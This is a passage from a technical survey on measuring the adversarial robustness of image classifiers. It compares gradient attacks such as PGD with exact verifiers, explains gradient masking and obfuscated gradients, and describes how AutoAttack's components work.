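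These misses could be considered minor, since an image whose nearest adversarial example lies at 0.39 isn't robust at radius 0.4 but is robust at 0.38, and the choice of 0.4 was somewhat arbitrary. However, Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

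### How close attacks come to the smallest possible change

Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, rather than for any such change within a fixed radius. A verifier can test these attacks by finding the true minimum for comparison. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which balances the size of a change against how close it comes to producing the wrong class.

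The experiment used two versions of a network for MNIST, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples, each with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, the attack targeted each of the nine incorrect digits, which gave 90 cases per network. In every case, a binary search using Reluplex started from the attack's result and looked for adversarial examples closer to the original image, until the minimum distance was known to within 0.001.

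The attack's changes were on average within about 12% of the minimum for both networks, measured by the largest change to any pixel. But in many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack found, so the attack's change was between 1.4 and 1.7 times as large as necessary.

The average covers only the cases Reluplex finished, which were 38 of 90 on the normal network and 81 of 90 on the other. On the normal network, the finished cases had smaller changes than the rest, so they may not be typical.

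If the attack did badly at turning an image into one digit, it often did badly for other digits too. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the verifier improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target digit. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum.

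Random steps before the attack did not help much, but a small step towards the nearest adversarial example let the attack find it. However, a tester knows that direction only after the verifier has solved the problem. As the previous section described, repeated restarts in this situation give the same wrong result.

An error in distance does not always cause an error in robust accuracy. Suppose an image's nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.18 and the attack finds one at 0.26. The tester correctly counts the image as robust at a radius of 0.1 and as not robust at 0.3. The tester is wrong only at radii between 0.18 and 0.26. An average error of 12% can therefore produce a large or a small attack gap, depending on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the radius.

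The attack's errors barely affected the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both, the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification was 4.3 times as large after adversarial training by the attack's measurements, and 4.2 times as large by the exact ones. The ratios are close because the attack overestimated this change by a similar proportion for both networks. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the necessary change smaller.

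Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, made a similar comparison on 50 MNIST images and two tiny networks, measuring changes by Euclidean distance. The changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack were on average 3% larger than the minimum for one network and 7% larger for the other, and at worst 45% larger for both. An older attack, L-BFGS, was better on average for one network but much worse for the other, where its worst result was 2.3 times the minimum.

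Their own attack found the smallest adversarial change for all 50 images on both networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, which makes the smallest change inside any one region easy to find. The attack samples regions at random and finds the smallest change in each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so on larger networks the attack can visit only a small fraction of them. But the result shows that another attack can find a minimum that gradient descent misses.

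PGD can miss adversarial examples even with many steps and restarts. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to make a small convolutional network misclassify an MNIST image of an 8 at a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within that radius that made the network classify the image as a 2. This example proves that such misses exist, but one image isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

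Their results for whole networks are more reassuring. At radius 0.2, one network classified 93.07% of images correctly under the same PGD settings, and a verifier proved 92.73% of the images safe. The attack therefore missed at most 34 vulnerable images in 10,000. Tjeng and colleagues found 114 missed images at that radius. The two results come from different networks, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the stronger attack.

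### What verifiers could handle by 2026

In 2017, according to Carlini, Katz and colleagues, verifiers could handle only networks with a few hundred units. Verifiers have improved considerably since then, and an annual competition now compares them on common problems with fixed time limits. The 2025 competition had 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 24. The tool α,β-CROWN won both. It uses a graphics processor to compute bounds, and when the bounds are too loose, it splits ReLUs into cases.

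In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. These included all 18 on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the 18 allowed changes to only one pixel. It also solved 123 of 200 problems on small vision transformers, in which each colour value could change by at most 1/255.

The competition also provides a new measurement of PGD. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that uses only PGD to look for counterexamples. Its results can be compared with those of complete verifiers on sets where every problem has a known answer.

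- ACAS Xu consists of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They have five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Of 186 safety properties, 47 are false, and PGD found counterexamples to 38 of them. It missed 19%.
- safeNLP consists of two small networks that classify sentences. Of 1,080 properties, 662 are false, and PGD found a counterexample to every one.

The same program missed 19% of the counterexamples in the ACAS Xu set and none in the other, so a success rate measured on one kind of network is a poor guide to the rate on another. The 19% is not strictly an attack gap, because some of the ACAS Xu properties are not about small changes to an input.

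A certified figure depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs. On the vision transformers, one tool returned proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool returned more than 123. The benchmark's designers had mostly removed problems with known adversarial examples, and they warn that false proofs may therefore go undetected. Other benchmarks include planted adversarial examples to catch false proofs. Rounding can also cause errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. An input very close to the boundary between two classes can therefore be classified differently when the network runs.

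### The distance between certified and attack figures

Even when some images remain undecided, a tester can bound R between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. On MNIST these bounds can be very close. For the digit classifier mentioned earlier, only 64 of 10,000 images remain undecided. One of the networks from Gowal and colleagues has an even narrower range at radius 0.1, from 97.77% to 97.89%.

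For CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues report results for four networks that were trained to be certifiable. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images. If it finishes without a proof, it has found an adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy can exceed the certified accuracy by at most the share of images that ran out of time.

| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified | Out of time | Range for R |
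|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy may be higher than the other network's. A ranking by certified accuracy can thus be wrong because the verifier may fail to certify more robust inputs on one network than on another, just as a ranking by attack results can be wrong because the attack may miss more adversarial examples on one network than on another.

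At 8/255, the ranges are narrow, but the networks are weak. The leading networks on the RobustBench leaderboard score more than 73% under attack at this radius, about twice the best certified figure in the table. This difference of about 38 points is between different networks, so it is not an attack gap. Part of it must be a real difference in robustness, because R for CNN-7 cannot exceed the 57.19% of images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

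The range is probably much wider for the leaderboard networks. Within their time limits, Gowal and colleagues could not prove anything useful about the networks they had trained against PGD. If the same is true of the leaderboard networks, the lower end of their range is close to 0.

The training method matters more here than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with identical architectures and 4,804 ReLUs each. In the network trained for provable robustness, 121 ReLUs were undecided for an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In the one trained against PGD, 546 were undecided, verification took 136 seconds, and 3% of the images remained unresolved. Training for provable robustness makes a network easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues found that, after such training, even a very crude method of proof comes close to the exact answer. On CIFAR-10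 at 8/255, it certified 31.56% of the images for one of their networks, against 32.04% with a solver that needed far more computation.

The exact measurements come mostly from networks that were selected or trained to be easy to verify, and it is unclear how well PGD's success rate on them applies to other networks. A network whose ReLUs rarely change state is nearly linear within the ball, which should make its gradients more useful to PGD than usual. In that case, PGD would miss more vulnerable images on the leaderboard networks than it did on these. The table of exact results shows little sign of such an effect at radius 0.1, where PGD succeeded on 88% of vulnerable images for the network trained against PGD and 89% for the one trained for provable robustness. However, the two networks have different architectures, and both are tiny by current standards.

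## Experiments on how gradient-based attacks fail

A verifier can count the adversarial examples that PGD misses, but it can't show why PGD misses them. To find out, researchers change one part of the attack, or rescale the model's scores without changing its decisions, and then measure accuracy again. These changes don't affect the model's true robust accuracy, R, so if the measured accuracy falls by 20 points, the first attack overstated R by at least 20 points. This method needs no proofs, so it works on networks of any size.

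### Defensive distillation and the term "gradient masking"

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image and so has no gradient for an attack to follow. They also tested defensive distillation, then one of the two most successful defenses.

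A classifier converts its class scores, called logits and written z_1 to z_K, into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to this function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then uses the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

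Defensive distillation looked effective in early tests. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that it mitigated two standard attacks: the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and a method that uses derivatives to build up a change iteratively. According to Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%.

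Papernot and colleagues trained distilled networks on handwritten digits at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed the gradient on the distilled network. They then trained an undistilled substitute on labels the distilled network assigned to their inputs, and ran the same single-step attack on the substitute. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples, but their own gradients did not lead to them.

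They found a similar effect in adversarial training. When the training examples had changes of size 0.15, a direct attack with changes of size 0.3 succeeded on 10% of images, and an attack through a substitute succeeded on 39%. When the training examples had changes of size 0.3, the rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. They concluded that training against very small changes can mask gradients, and that defending against larger ones was more promising.

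In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the attack's failure to the size of the logits. The softmax divides the logits by 100 during training at a temperature of 100, so the network learns to produce very large ones. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided but remain large, which pushes the probability of one class almost exactly to 1. They shrank the logits inside the attack and made two other minor changes. The attack could then make the network classify 96.4% of the digits as a class the attacker had chosen, by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

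In their other paper that year, Carlini and Wagner presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image, on both distilled and undistilled networks. These attacks have no fixed limit on how much they can change an image, so their 100% success rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.5%. *Extending Defensive Distillation*, a 2017 paper on improving the method, accepts the diagnosis, explaining that distillation destroys the gradients that some attacks need and does not reduce the model's error.

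### Why a confident model can have a zero gradient

The calculus behind this failure is short. For an image with correct class y and a temperature of 1, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_i is p_i. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the gradient becomes

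∇CE = Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇(z_i − z_y).

Each term in the gradient points in a direction that raises a wrong class's logit relative to the correct one, as the attacker wants, but the term is weighted by the probability of that wrong class. If the correct class's logit is 20 higher than the wrong class's, the weight is at most about 2 × 10^−9, and if it is 100 higher, at most about 4 × 10^−44.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small weights would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these entries as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and values smaller in magnitude than about 1.2 × 10^−38 lose accuracy or become exactly zero, which is called underflow. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point if every entry becomes zero.

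Rounding distorts the gradient well before underflow does. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so when the correct logit leads by 20, the computer stores p_y as exactly 1. The factor 1 − p_y is then zero, which removes the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit and leaves only the parts that raise the wrong logits.

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided all its logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which keeps the logits in the same order and so does not change the model's decision on any image. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at each scale. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. The measured accuracy fell sharply when the logits were smaller. Croce and Hein also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the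 logits.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same model. Its attack rescales the logits at every step, based on the current difference between the two highest. The model classifies 81.30% of unchanged images correctly. PGD reduced this only to 79.12% in 100 steps with the ordinary loss, but to 40.12% in 100 steps with the rescaled loss. The ordinary loss therefore had an attack gap of at least 39 points, and PGD with that loss had succeeded on at most about 5% of the vulnerable images. The model's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not overstated its robustness by this much.

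Logits can also be too small. For a correctly classified image, multiplying the logits by c makes the useful part of the gradient proportional to c(1 − p), where p is the correct class's probability after rescaling. This product is small when c is small, and also when c is large, because p is then close to 1. With only two classes, the product is largest when the correct class's rescaled logit leads the other by about 1.28. With more classes, the best value of c depends on all the logits, and Yu and colleagues recompute it at every step. An earlier version of their attack always rescaled the lead to 1 and reached 40.15% on the same model, so the exact value hardly matters once the logits are in a reasonable range.

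On the 14 other CIFAR-10 models that they attacked under the l-infinity limit, the rescaled loss gave robustness figures 0.6 to 3.2 points lower than the ordinary loss did. They attribute this gap to floating-point error too, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Rescaling also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, which changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic. Running the ordinary loss with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two effects.

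Gradients can vanish inside a network too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes saturated sigmoid networks, whose training pushes the units towards the flat ends of an S-shaped function. Small changes to the input then barely affect a unit's output, so attacks that follow gradients fail.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

A network can learn misleading gradients during training, which is one form of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose construction makes masking unavoidable. The paper describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way to attack defenses that rely on each.

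Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A slight change to the colour value usually leaves the row the same, so the derivative is zero. A later defense, k-winners-take-all, also makes the classifier's output change in jumps.

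The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which simplifies the defense only when computing the gradient, as in the repair of the CLEVER score. Suppose a defense first processes the image with a function g and then applies an ordinary classifier f. If g(x) is close to x, as with JPEG compression, the derivative of g is roughly that of a function that returns its input unchanged. For a current image x̂, this gives

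∇_x f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇_x f(x) at x = g(x̂).

More generally, the attacker can replace any layer that interferes with the gradients with a similar smooth function when computing them. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp that starts to rise where the original function jumps from 0 to 1. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When they also used the smooth function for the prediction, the attack became much weaker against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defense.

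Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices, such as switching off some of the network's units. Each run then gives a different gradient, and a single one can point the wrong way. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), attacks the average result. If the defense applies a random transformation t from a distribution 𝒯, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

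∇ E_(t∼𝒯) f(t(x)) = E_(t∼𝒯) ∇f(t(x)) ≈ (1/k) Σ_(i=1..k) ∇f(t_i(x)).

The attacker draws several random transformations at each step and averages their gradients. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from a single transformation then has the right sign only 63% of the time. Averaging 10 gradients raises this to 85%, and averaging 100 raises it to almost 100%.

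Gradients vanish or explode when a defense passes the image through a long chain of computations, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. A hundred factors of 0.9 make a gradient about 40,000 times smaller, and a hundred factors of 1.1 make it about 14,000 times larger. Defense-GAN, for example, uses repeated optimization steps to replace the input with a similar image from an image-generating model, then classifies that image.

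The remedy for such defenses is reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the defense's processing step g leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z without differentiating through the long chain. For Defense-GAN, h can be the image generator.

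### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on defenses from nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. One of them proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, not a complete defense. Each attack stayed within the threat model of the paper it targeted. The table gives the accuracy of each defense without additional adversarial training.

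| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Dataset and limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 (Euclidean) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
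| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (Euclidean) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken.

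Designers of defenses had often tried strong attacks themselves. For thermometer encoding, they built a version of PGD that worked on the encoded inputs. It left an accuracy of 50%, or 80% after adversarial training with the same attack. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without any encoding gives 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. The original paper had also reported that adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the designers' own attack. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, and Athalye and colleagues list failure to do so among several warning signs of masking.

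The designers of random resizing and padding had attacked a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT draws new patterns at every step and reduced that share to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs. The designers of stochastic activation pruning had tried only a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step broke the defense.

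Reparameterization contributed less to these results than BPDA did. Athalye and colleagues used it to show that an ideal version of Defense-GAN, which always finds the closest image the generator can produce, would have 0% accuracy. But the real defense finds the closest image only approximately, so the attack failed against it. They then tried BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. BPDA also broke PixelDefend, reducing its accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

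Athalye and colleagues could not lower the reported accuracy under attack for two of the nine defenses. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which trains on examples made with PGD. Its gradients seem to be useful, since attacks that follow them succeed on many images. Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% on a CIFAR-10 model of this kind, 3 points below the reported 47.04%, but that correction is small compared with those for most of the other defenses.

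The other was cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on an earlier model to the training data. Its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack because they had run a strong attack themselves. Adversarial training with PGD keeps more than 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

### Gradients that cancel each other

An attack can also fail when the gradient is neither zero nor random. Many attacks maximize the margin, whose gradient has two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) studies the case where these parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

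In an invented example, the image is a single number that starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction. The correct logit starts at 2. It falls by 3 per unit to the right between −0.2 and 0.2, and is flat elsewhere. The wrong logit starts at 0 and rises by 1.5 per unit to the left. The attack tries to increase the margin, which is the wrong logit minus the correct one. It moves right because the correct logit changes faster than the wrong one near 0. It stops at 0.2, where the margin is −1.7 and the prediction is still correct. At −2, the wrong logit is 3 and the correct one is 2.6, so the model would be wrong. An attack that raised only the wrong logit would have moved left and found this adversarial example.

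Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on five CIFAR-10 defenses, using the full margin and each of its two parts alone (raising the wrong logit and lowering the correct one). For ordinary adversarial training, the full margin worked better than either part, as expected. For the other four defenses, raising the wrong logit alone fooled the model more often than the full margin did. On these four, the cross-entropy loss did about as well as lowering the correct logit alone, which suggests that the larger part dominated that loss too.

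Their own attack begins with one of the two parts, alternating between them at each restart, and then switches to the full margin. Against this attack, six of 17 defenses based on adversarial training scored more than 2 points lower than against the best other single attack. Ma and colleagues report that the checks for obfuscated gradients do not detect the problem, and they name label smoothing as one of its major causes. This common technique trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1, and developers often use it for reasons unrelated to attacks.

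### Masking in networks without a defense

Gradient masking can occur even in networks that nobody has tried to defend. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) examined ordinarily trained image classifiers and found three causes of masking.

The first cause of failure is a loss close to zero, as in defensive distillation. Large weights can cause this by producing large logits, and ordinary training does not necessarily prevent them. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, for which the loss is large. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 4/255, this reduced accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under a single-step attack.

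Another cause is that units switch on or off as the image changes. The gradient reflects only the ReLUs that are currently active, and a large step can activate a different set. In one network, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and changed which input was largest in 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. To correct for this, Lee and Chandrakasan used BPDA with smooth versions of ReLU and max-pooling. This usually changed the results for PGD by less than a percentage point, probably because PGD takes small steps, but it lowered one network's accuracy under a single-step attack by 10 points.

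Finally, attacks on some networks need more steps to succeed. A network trained with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights had an accuracy of 7.11% after 5 steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for one trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%, so the apparent benefit of the penalty came from stopping the attack too early.

Such errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about what makes a network robust. In one test with a Euclidean limit, a network 16 times as wide as another was 10.14 points more accurate under PGD. After corrections for the first two causes, the difference was 0.41 points. In another experiment, removing weights from a large network seemed to lower its robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the drop was less than one point with the corrected attacks. The corrections had much less effect on the results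 for adversarial training, where they lowered accuracy under PGD only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the most extreme case, in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in an oval on a ballot. These networks had no defense either. For one image, one network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10^−43, but the computer returned zero, so the whole gradient was zero. In another network of the same type, trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty ovals, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD.

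The ballot researchers attacked that second network with a PGD variant that sets its step sizes automatically. With the cross-entropy loss, the network's accuracy was 100% at every limit they tried, up to 255/255. At that limit the attacker may replace the image with any other image, so R has to be 0% and the attack gap was 100 points. When the attack used the difference between the two logits instead, accuracy was 0%. Lee and Chandrakasan had described the same problem of zero gradients in undefended classifiers five years earlier, though the ballot researchers believed they were the first to see it.

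Lee and Chandrakasan also checked how much of a known attack gap their corrections could explain. For the CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, whose R lies between 22.40% and 22.71%, the corrections lowered the accuracy under PGD from 23.49% to 22.86%, which closed more than half of the gap. For an MNIST network with an exact robust accuracy of 52.40% at radius 0.4, they lowered the accuracy under PGD from 54.96% to 54.09%, which closed about a third of the gap. Lee and Chandrakasan suggest that the rest may come from unidentified causes or from flaws in their corrections.

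## How a parameter-free attack ensemble works

Many of the failures in the previous section came from poorly chosen settings, such as the loss or the number of steps. The tester is often the designer of the defense, who has little reason to look for better settings because a stronger attack lowers the robustness figure they hope to publish. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could end up with poor evaluations, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defense.

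The step size, for example, is hard to choose because the best value differs between models. Croce and Hein ran PGD on many models with 100 iterations and five restarts, using a loss described below. Let ε be the limit on the change to each colour value. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy under attack of 61.40% with a step size of ε/10 and 38.23% with a step size of 2ε. On another model, the smaller step made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 45.46%, compared with 50.03% for the larger step.

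AutoAttack fixes all such settings in advance and runs four different attacks. The tester supplies only the model, the images and the limit on perturbation size. The results can differ a lot from those of plain PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with a fast form of adversarial training averaged 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

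### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with large steps to explore the ball and takes smaller ones when progress slows. Let η be the step size, L the loss and Π the projection into the ball. The first step is an ordinary PGD step. Each later step computes

z = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_(k−1)) ).

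The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous movement. Suppose a colour value was originally 120, may range from 112 to 128, and has just moved from 116 to 120. With a step size of 16 and a positive gradient, the ordinary step would reach 136, which the projection reduces to 128. The new value is 120 + 0.75 · 8 + 0.25 · 4 = 127.

The full procedure is as follows.

1. Set η to 2ε, which is enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
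2. Take steps as above, and remember the image with the highest loss so far.
3. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.
4. After halving η, continue from the image with the highest loss instead of the current one.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6% of the budget. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

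- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

In the first interval, for instance, the first condition is met unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raise the loss. The second condition detects cycles in which the loss rises for several steps, drops sharply and rises again without reaching a new maximum. With a limit of 8/255, halving the step size at all eight checkpoints would reduce it from 16/255 to 0.0625/255.

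The user chooses only the number of iterations. This choice affects the whole run because the checkpoints are set as fractions of that number. A run with 1,000 iterations explores for longer than one with 100, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. When PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running more of them does not by itself make the attack strong.

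Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the other 11 were models with masked gradients, where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps acts as a partly informed random search. The average gain from Auto-PGD was small. It left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often did best. Changing the loss as well reduced the average to 48.53%.

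### A loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits

The cross-entropy loss can fail when a model's logits are large, as the rescaling experiment in the previous section showed. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that stays the same when someone adds a constant to every logit or multiplies them all by a positive number, since neither changes the model's decision.

The margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, already meets the first requirement because the constant cancels. To meet the second, one can divide the margin by another difference between logits, so that the multiplier cancels too. The difference between the two highest logits would not work as the divisor. For a correctly classified image, it is the same size as the margin, so the ratio would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide by the difference between the highest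 and third-highest logits. With z_(1), z_(2) and so on for the logits in descending order, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = (max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when the model is wrong. The divisor steers the attack towards images whose two highest logits are close together and well above the third, so that a small further change can alter the decision.

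AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to raise the logit of one chosen wrong class t above the correct one:

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

The divisor has to change because t may be the class with the third-highest logit. In that case, the old divisor would keep the loss at −1 for any correctly classified image.

The table gives an invented example with four classes. The first logit belongs to the correct class, and the third class is the target in the targeted loss.

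| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 4, 2 | 0.051 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.857 |
| 15, 12, 9, 7 (5 added) | 0.051 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.857 |
| 100, 70, 40, 20 (multiplied by 10) | 9 × 10^−14 | −30 | −0.5 | −0.857 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy in the last row rounds to zero, while both DLR losses are unchanged.

The plain margin did about as well as the DLR loss on most models, but for a given model it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, aiming the targeted form of the DLR loss at nine classes in turn beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 cases. The largest improvement lowered a model's accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted form needs at least four classes, so a tester cannot use it on two-class models such as the ballot classifiers.

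### An attack that looks for the smallest change

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB). FAB looks for the adversarial example closest to the original image, whereas Auto-PGD looks for any adversarial example inside the ball. AutoAttack checks whether the example FAB finds is within the limit. A single run of FAB therefore gives a robust accuracy for every limit.

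FAB relies on the decision boundary, the set of images on which the correct class and a wrong class have equal logits. Near the current image, it treats the logits as linear functions. For an l-infinity limit, the estimated distance to the boundary with class t is then

|z_t − z_y| / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖_1,

where the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the correct class leads by 2 and the divisor is 100, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or roughly 5/255. One run has the following steps.

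1. Estimate the boundary from the logits and gradients at the current image.
2. Find the closest point on this estimated boundary to the current image, and the closest point to the original image, both within the valid pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly past the boundary. The second point gets a weight of at most 10% and keeps the search near the original.
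4. If the model misclassifies the new image, save it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then move 10% of the way back towards the original and continue.
5. After the last iteration, take three steps of a modified binary search on the line between the best adversarial example and the original.

The maximum weight of 10% is the value Croce and Hein used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they overshot the boundary by 5%.

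Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of FAB's distance formula by the same amount, so the scale of the logits doesn't affect FAB. FAB also has no step size. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a better step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without either correction.

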